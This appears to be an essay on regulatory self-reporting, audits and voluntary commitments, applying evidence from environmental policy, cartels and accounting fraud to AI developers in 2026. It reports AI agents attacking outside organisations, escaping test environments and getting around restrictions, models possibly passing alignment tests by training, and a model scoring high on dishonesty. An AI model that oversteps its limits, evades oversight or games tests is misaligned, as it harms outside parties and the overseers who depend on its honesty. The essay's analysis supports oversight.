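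A 2008 version of the work suggests an important exception for facilities with poor records. After committing to self-policing, facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence for this only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with more problematic histories. This gives a regulator short of inspectors no evidence that it can safely skip firms with bad records when they promise to police themselves.

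The model's main prediction, that firms confess more when they fear being caught, has some direct support. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities recently subject to enforcement measures were more likely to disclose a violation under the Audit Policy. The EPA doesn't choose its targets at random, so part of the difference may come from the kind of facility it pursues. Still, inspections help give companies a reason to confess, so a regulator can't count on confessions to replace them.

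### Cartels and the race to confess

Price-fixing is a harder test, because the violation is serious and the firms hide it carefully. In August 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity from criminal charges to the first cartel member to come forward before an investigation began, if it met certain conditions. The department also made immunity possible after an investigation had started, and extended protection to executives who cooperated.

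A cartel member can be exposed by its partners as well as by the authority. Suppose the authority has a 5% chance of uncovering a cartel on its own, and each member thinks there is a 40% chance that a partner will confess first. Each member would then put its chance of being caught at 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 43%. Most of that risk comes from the other members, but they have reason to hurry to confess only if they think the authority will prosecute whoever confesses second.

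Researchers can't count undetected cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, inferred the leniency policy's effect from the timing of discoveries over about twenty years. If leniency helps the authority detect existing cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the policy begins. If it also discourages firms from forming new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found both patterns, and the estimates imply that the detection rate rose by about 62% and the rate at which cartels formed fell by about 59%.

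The two effects can combine to reduce the number of cartels found. If there are 100 cartels and the authority finds 10 a year, a 62% improvement in detection raises that to 16 in the first year. If the number of cartels eventually falls to 41, the authority finds fewer than seven a year, even though it is better at finding them. Anyone who looked only at the count would think enforcement had weakened. The count would also fall if firms stopped confessing.

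Miller's figures depend on this model of how cartels form and end. The policy changed nationwide at once, so there was no group of unaffected American cartels for comparison, and courts were also imposing heavier antitrust fines in the 1990s. Heavier fines alone would not easily explain a jump followed by a lasting fall, but the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect.

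An AI developer that skips a safety test usually has no co-conspirator who might confess first to win immunity. The nearest equivalents are its employees, its testing contractors and the cloud companies that supply its computing power, any of whom may know what happened. California protects some of the employees from retaliation, but it offers the developer no fixed reduction in penalties for confessing, which can make silence attractive. Suppose an incident report would reveal that a developer broke its own safety framework. Reporting might then bring the maximum penalty of $1 million for the breach. If the developer stayed silent and was caught, it could face $2 million, because failing to report carries a separate penalty of up to $1 million. On legal penalties alone, the developer gains by reporting only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 50%. If it broke no rule before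 the incident, reporting exposes it to no penalty, so it doesn't have this reason to stay silent.

### Auditors who reported what plants wanted

Regulators can also get information by making firms hire an auditor. In Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to have an environmental audit each year and submit the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

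In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then back-checked some of the plants by repeating the auditors' measurements. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

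Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulate matter, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came mainly from the terms of the job and not from choosing more honest auditors.

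Emissions at the plants with reformed audits also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. That makes sense, because Gujarat's regulator mostly penalized extreme violators, and an honest audit could now expose them.

The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid and whether anyone checked the work, so it can't show which change mattered most or whether one would have been enough alone. The changes also depended on a regulator willing to act on the audits. If Gujarat had punished nobody, plants would have had little reason to mind an honest audit or to clean up after one.

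### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI developers often didn't know what their own models had done. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks.

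OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) attributes the review to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which log what a model did during a test, and announced on 30 July that its models had entered or interacted with the systems of three outside organizations. Two of the three had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026). The earliest incident dated from April, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), so the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months.

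In August, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. They found it while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

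An outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, discovered another problem when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a simulated hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August. It had run the tests itself, so it could look for problems without Anthropic's logs or permission.

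A victim, a competitor's announcement, preparations for an outside review and a government tester each revealed incidents that the developer's routine monitoring had missed. Under the self-reporting model, these would count as failures to look for incidents, which come before any decision about whether to report them. Threatening to punish a company for hiding an incident does little if the company hasn't found it. The threat can still help indirectly if developers know that a regulator will ask why they didn't look.

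Fear of the law is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's disclosures. Two of the victims hadn't noticed anything, and incidents that injured nobody could easily fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. The company had other reasons to come forward. It needed to notify the victims, and once it had, it could no longer count on secrecy. OpenAI's announcement had also made the subject news, so a later leak would have looked worse. Anthropic's employees may have insisted on disclosure, or its managers may have thought it was right. The evidence doesn't show which of these motives mattered.

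Anthropic's admissions in its August risk report were also more serious than most of those made under the EPA's Audit Policy. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters against help with chemical and biological weapons had been off for contractors' chats for eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses another episode, in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Readers of the report can't tell how serious the problems that Anthropic left out were.

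### Nineteen cases and more than eighty

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The California Attorney General alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If both figures were for the same kind of incident, OpenAI would have kept at least three quarters of them from the public.

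There is no good basis for assuming that the complaint's figure of 80 losses of control and OpenAI's published cases count the same thing. The complaint doesn't define a loss of control, and OpenAI's cases are examples of misbehavior, which is a different category. An agent that escaped one layer of a test environment but was stopped by the next could count as a loss of control, even though nobody outside was affected. One published case might also cover many separate failures, since the complaint says hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The two counts may also cover different periods.

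An even looser definition gives a far larger number. Brinsa cites Axios reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models got around their restrictions or tried to. Most are not known to have caused any harm, many were failed attempts, and testers had deliberately provoked some. Without an agreed definition, a developer could reduce its reported total by describing the same events differently, and a more careful developer could look worse because it searched harder.

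A list of all the incidents would settle the matter. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about every incident it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, even an authority with the power to demand documents couldn't check OpenAI's 19 cases against the company's own records.

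### What METR could check

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outside evaluator's findings depend on access. In a May review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but other information, including its own tests of the model, reassured it.

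Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had less information. They reviewed the August report's claim that the risk from misalignment was low, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could test its reasoning and see examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

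A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument or differences between two versions of a document, but it can't establish that the document is true. If Anthropic's staff had failed to notice an incident, both versions would have omitted it, and the reviewers had no logs to check for it.

In November METR published another review, covering the August report's section on automated research, this time with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Until then, outsiders had mostly had to take the developer's word on such questions. The two reviews covered different risks, so greater access may not be the only reason the second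 reached a more specific finding.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The essay responded to a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei compared this to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't ask them to leave.

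METR has published criticism of Anthropic, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who reported whatever numbers kept their clients happy. But the terms of its reviews show that it depends on Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. This is an improvement because readers can at least see that something is missing, but Anthropic can still choose a more agreeable reviewer next year.

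Copying the Gujarat reforms would solve only part of the problem, because even an honest auditor with secure funding would have difficulty assessing the risk from an AI system. A technician with the right equipment can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests.

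Incidents are easier to check than overall risk because they leave logs, but random checks would rarely find the worst ones. If each of Anthropic's first three incidents appeared in only one of the 141,000 transcripts, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one. Among 481 million transcripts, a random sample of one million would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the four incidents. An auditor therefore needs access to the whole archive, freedom to decide how to search it, and some assurance that it is complete. Anthropic missed its fourth incident because it searched the wrong set of files.

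Legal risk could make developers less willing to grant that access. According to Brinsa, the FTC is investigating several AI companies and plans to ask METR for information, so what a developer shows an evaluator may become evidence against it. Weaker enforcement can therefore make developers more willing to disclose, an effect the simple self-reporting model misses. Suppose a developer would gain 40 in trust by disclosing a breach that otherwise has a 20% chance of coming out. If the breach becomes known, the developer loses 20 in reputation, plus a fine of 100 if the authority acts. If the authority acts on half of the breaches it knows about, the average loss from a known breach is 70. Disclosure raises the chance of that loss from 20% to 100%, adding 56 to the developer's expected loss. That is more than the 40 it would gain, so it stays silent. If the authority acts on only one in ten,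 the average loss is 30, disclosure adds 24, and the developer comes forward.

An authority that loses its lawyers might therefore receive more reports from developers that have other reasons to be open, even though it is less able to punish the violations they admit. If it loses its inspectors, whistleblowers or access to logs, hidden violations are less likely to be discovered, and developers have less reason to look for them or report them.

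## Promises kept without a regulator

AI developers made most of their safety promises before any authority could punish them for breaking one. If enforcement weakened, they would return to roughly that position, and other firms, customers, investors and employees would have to hold them to those promises. American chemical companies have worked under a voluntary code since 1989. Each company sets its own targets and reports on its own progress, as AI developers do under their safety frameworks.

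### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careless firms hurt the reputation of careful ones. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices but set no performance levels. One code requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less office paper. Chief executives sign a yearly self-assessment. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, an approach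 one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions that members and non-members had to report to the EPA for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

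The firms that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than their peers, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record. However, that comparison relied on few changes in membership, which grew only from 130 firms to 160 in six years. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

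Dirty firms may join a self-regulation program to deflect criticism, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might push Dow Chemical to join, but it wouldn't directly change emissions from Dow's plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner after pressure elsewhere leads their company to join, the program is probably the cause.

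Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, nearly as much as the average plant in the study cut in four years. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee in several versions of the analysis and no reduction in the others. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither the paper nor the draft found that membership reduced pollution on average. King and Lenox suggest that this may be because membership makes firms look alike to outsiders and lets a firm point to the code after an accident as proof that it took care.

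Membership did appear to reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Self-interest probably explains the improvement, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors.

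From 2005 the association required outside certification. Andrew King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists third-party checks among the features of more successful programs. But two studies of the years 1996 to 2010 detected no effect from certification in this case. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions at 821 plants, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined accidents at 1,136. The studies could have missed a modest improvement. Certifiers may also have been checking the wrong thing. The codes describe procedures, so a certifier could confirm that a company had a waste-reduction plan without asking whether it produced less waste. An auditor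 who checks whether an AI developer followed its own framework would have the same problem if the framework only requires the developer to carry out an assessment.

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that works. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits the industry's own institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies and little price competition. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete hard, and no American regulator can shut down a model as the commission could shut down a reactor.

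Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up Responsible Care. An industry can evidently repair its reputation without reducing its pollution, so AI developers have a reason to sign a common code whether or not they intend to keep it.

### Surveillance without threats

Short and Toffel, who also studied confessions under the EPA's Audit Policy, asked when a promise of self-policing changes what a firm does. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), they followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and examined which of those that had committed to police themselves went on to improve their compliance.

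Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made them under an explicit threat of sanctions. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums this up as "regulators' watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". Facilities with a poor compliance record were also less likely to follow through.

Threats and surveillance probably work at different moments. A facility that signs up because the regulator has threatened it has little reason to do more once it has signed. Surveillance works afterwards, when someone can check whether the facility kept its promise. A threat may also crowd out a manager's own wish to comply, as Earnhart and Friesen suggested for chemical plants. If so, a developer that wrote a compliance framework only to avoid a penalty may put less effort into it than one that wrote its framework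 voluntarily, unless somebody checks.

The study compares facilities that chose to volunteer, and regulators chose which of them to watch, so unmeasured differences could explain part of the result. Those regulators could also impose fines, so the study can't show that surveillance works when nobody can punish what it reveals. In Gujarat, plants barely responded to extra inspections that seldom led to penalties, which suggests that surveillance works poorly without them. Short and Toffel themselves concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement. According to Ruvinsky, Short sees a role for activists as "another source of surveillance". Outside evaluators such as METR could play the same role for AI, but they would supplement a regulator's attention rather than replace it.

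### When misconduct costs a firm its reputation

The best evidence that markets can punish misconduct far more than the law does comes from financial misreporting. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for false accounts from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and most companies paid no fine or settlement. But on average, the 585 companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out.

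Some of that loss was a correction, because the shares had been overpriced while investors believed the false accounts. Karpoff and colleagues estimated the correction and the expected legal penalties, subtracted both from the total, and attributed the rest to reputation. For a company worth $1 billion before the news, the average loss would be $380 million, of which about $93 million would be the correction, $33 million legal penalties and $253 million lost reputation. The reputational figure may be too high because it includes anything the other two estimates miss, but it would have to be far too high for the true reputational loss to be smaller than the legal penalties.

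Pollution brings companies no significant reputational penalty. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies' shares fell when news of a violation broke, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. According to Mirova's summary of the study, the sample contained 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with documented fines for only 148. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke of the small sample of fines.

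The difference comes from who is harmed. Investors who relied on false accounts lose money, and lenders and suppliers learn that they can't trust the company's word, so they demand better terms or go elsewhere. People who live downstream of a polluting factory usually don't buy from it or lend to it, so they have no business to withdraw. In the accounting cases, the reputational penalty was also larger for firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that partners trust but can't enforce in court.

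In the compliance condition, R is therefore large for some breaches and close to zero for others. R also depends on p. Every company in the accounting study had come to the authorities' attention, and the market punished each one only when its misconduct became known. If the authorities investigated less, some companies would escape both the official penalty and the market's.

### Customers, investors and insurers

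Most frontier safety commitments protect people other than the developer's customers. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient notes isn't directly harmed if the developer skipped testing whether the model could help with biological weapons. By the logic of the pollution studies, a developer that broke such a promise would lose few customers.

Customers have a selfish reason to want developers to keep their commitments to control AI agents, because an agent that ignores its limits in a test might do the same inside a customer's computer systems. OpenAI's customers had that reason to worry after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But Anthropic announced its own incidents nine days later, so customers looking for a developer with a clean record had fewer choices. A reputational penalty would also be hard to see in sales figures while demand for AI is growing quickly, since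 a developer could lose some wary customers and still report higher revenue.

Investors might react more strongly if a developer misled them, for example by saying its agents were under control when its own logs showed otherwise. That is much closer to false accounting than to pollution, because it deceives the people who supply the money. An honest announcement that the company has dropped a safety promise carries no such risk, and some investors may welcome the savings, much as they welcomed the 2025 pause in foreign-bribery enforcement.

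Insurers could charge careless developers more, but only for losses that an insurer would have to pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and the developer's policy covers $500 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an average of $50 million in damage a year. It would save the insurer only $2.5 million of that, which is the largest discount it could afford to offer. If courts didn't hold the developer liable, the insurer would save nothing and have no reason to offer a discount.

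The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares market pressure with other ways of getting AI companies to protect their models from theft and misuse. It draws on expert interviews and seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The researchers rated the likelihood of compliance as high under government-enforced standards, medium-low under an industry-run certification scheme, and low under self-regulation. These ratings are their judgments, not measurements. Developers have commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying their models, so if self-regulation is weak even there, it is probably weaker for promises that only protect the public.

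### The resignations of September and October 2026

Unlike customers, employees may know about a broken promise before anyone outside the company does, and the most skilled of them are hard to replace. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

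As sanctions, these departures worked more through publicity than through the loss of staff. A company with thousands of applicants can survive losing a few researchers, even prominent ones. The researchers' warnings also came within about three months of the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to tell whether anything the companies did next was a response to the resignations, the incidents or the authorities. The threat of many more departures may matter most. If a large group of AI researchers refused to work on a release, they would have the kind of power that strong unions gave workers in Johnson's study of workplace safety. Someone who resigns alone gives up most of that power.

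Resignations can also make later breaches harder to detect. In a hypothetical safety team of 20 people, ten each have a 20% chance of reporting a serious breach, and the other ten each have a 2% chance. If they decide independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one reports it. If the ten most willing to speak up resign in protest, the chance falls to 18%. The employees California's AI law protects as whistleblowers are also the most likely to follow Bengio's advice. Former employees can still describe what they saw, but they won't see later breaches.

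A company could avoid some of these losses by giving safety staff real authority or by hiring people who worry less about safety. Hiring such people might restore its workforce without restoring the pressure to keep its promises.

### Promises that forestall a law

Firms sometimes restrain themselves to avoid a stricter law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modeled this as a contest between an industry and citizens who must spend time and money to get a law passed. Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. If firms voluntarily provided safeguards worth 70, the law would add only 30, and a campaign would no longer be worthwhile. If campaigning became harder and cost 60, safeguards worth 40 would be enough. If nobody could ever pass the law, firms would not have this reason to provide any safeguards.

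Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on toxic emissions. They found that firms cut emissions more where conservation groups had more members, and they used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. That threat is only one possible explanation, because places with many conservationists may also have choosier customers and stricter local officials. King's list of what successful programs share includes either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government action, which supports the general point.

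The White House commitments of July 2023 fit this pattern, since companies made them when Congress and the states were only beginning to consider laws. The motive is weaker for any single firm than for the industry. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A firm that cheats keeps all of its savings but bears only part of the burden of any new regulation. There are so few frontier developers, though, that each one's conduct visibly affects whether lawmakers act, so a large developer might keep its promises even if a rival doesn't.

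Whether this threat would survive weaker enforcement depends on why enforcement weakened. If California's attorney general ran short of lawyers, legislators could still respond to a scandal with a stricter law, and the governor's November 2026 announcement suggests that developers should take that possibility seriously. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer face the current penalties and would have much less reason to fear future ones. The European Union would then be the main remaining threat.

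### Whether conviction is enough

Some founders and employees of AI companies say that they entered the field because they feared what AI could do. If they mean it, they may keep promises that no market or authority would enforce. Lenox notes that the owners of a closely held firm can accept lower returns, a choice that the managers of a widely held firm would find harder to justify to shareholders. Anthropic's disclosures of its 2026 incidents are consistent with sincere concern about AI's dangers, but don't prove it.

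Conviction is less reliable when a promise becomes hard to keep. A founder may believe that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier. If a rival is about to release a stronger model, that belief is a reason to break a promise to pause, since pausing would give the lead to someone less careful. A founder who cared only about profit might make the same decision, and outsiders couldn't tell the two apart. The people who hold a conviction can also leave, lose control of the company or change their minds, while the published promise stays the same.

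The chemical firms that signed Responsible Care already polluted more than their peers, which is a reason not to treat a public commitment as evidence of conviction. Disclosing an incident that has already happened is also a fairly easy test to pass. A better test is whether a developer has ever kept a safety promise when doing so meant letting a competitor release first.

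## How AI developers kept promises that no law enforced

### The White House commitments of 2023

Sixteen companies eventually signed the commitments that the White House introduced in July 2023, but the government set up no system to check whether they kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every criterion, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

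The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cutoff. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, but each met only two of the three criteria.

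A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep details of their security from thieves. Some signatories also barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low scores on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Eight companies scored zero on bounties, yet a company with a bounty program would want to advertise it.

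High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, partly because those that made no audio or images passed automatically. The study can't show whether signing changed what any company did, because nobody knows what it would have done if it hadn't signed.

All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and no company met the criterion for helping citizens understand the technology. The compliance condition predicts roughly this pattern when the probability of enforcement is close to zero, with companies reliably keeping the promises they would have wanted to keep anyway and varying widely on the rest.

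### Frameworks that are hard to break

The White House commitments were brief and general, so a company's own safety framework should be a better standard for judging its conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined how much the frameworks of twelve companies committed them to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

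A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by copying their peers. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes risk decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

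These percentages depend on a demanding standard, which some of the same researchers had helped to develop. They also measure what companies wrote, not what the companies did. A company with a thin framework might still be careful in practice, and it might keep every promise because it made so few.

Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe", with no way to measure them. Suppose a framework promises a pause "as appropriate" if a model poses a "severe" risk, and the company releases a model that gives a novice some help with a biological weapon. The company can argue that the risk wasn't severe, or that a pause wasn't appropriate. Even an outsider with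 every test result couldn't prove a breach, so better inspections would do little to make enforcement more likely.

Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clear justification. If a company publishes neither a list of changes nor the reasons for them, readers can't easily tell whether it has learned something about the risk or just wants commitments that are easier to meet.

### xAI and its honesty threshold

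A company can escape a promise by breaking it, by reading it so narrowly that it doesn't apply, or by rewriting it. A company and its critics may disagree about which of these it did, as they did over a model that Elon Musk's xAI released in August 2025.

xAI was already late by then. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 20 February, named tests of dangerous knowledge but left the threshold for at least one of them as "X%", with 15% as an example. The company said that it would set thresholds for malicious use in a future version. Dataconomy reported that the draft applied only to unspecified future models, and that xAI then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August.

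In its finished framework, xAI set an unusually clear rule that it would release a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model knowingly makes false statements. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty score of 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's monitoring. xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

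*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published soon afterwards, quotes the rule and points out that it makes no exception for coding models. By that wording, xAI broke its promise and justified doing so with an exception that the rule didn't contain. xAI has some room to argue otherwise, because it introduces the framework as an outline of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with coding agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, so the exception makes little sense as a safety measure.

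The breach may not have put anyone in much danger. According to the critique, MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so meeting the threshold would have been little reassurance. The threshold was also easy to meet, at least nominally. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, met it with a score of 49%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move a score by one or two percentage points, so that result barely separates the model from one that failed.

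Critics could identify this breach because xAI had published a numerical limit. If it had promised only an "acceptable" level of honesty, nobody could have proved that a dishonesty rate of 71.9% was too high. Developers who expect outsiders to check therefore have a reason to avoid numbers. In a later framework, xAI (2026) said it applies its risk management process "as appropriate" and may change its approach as it learns more.

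### Google's late and missing reports

Google has twice released a powerful model before publishing a report on it. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google called the release experimental and published a card about three weeks later. The company had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models' capabilities and safety, but it treated experimental releases as exempt. The public could already use the model, so calling it experimental didn't change any danger it posed.

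The second case came in February 2026, after California's law took effect. Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

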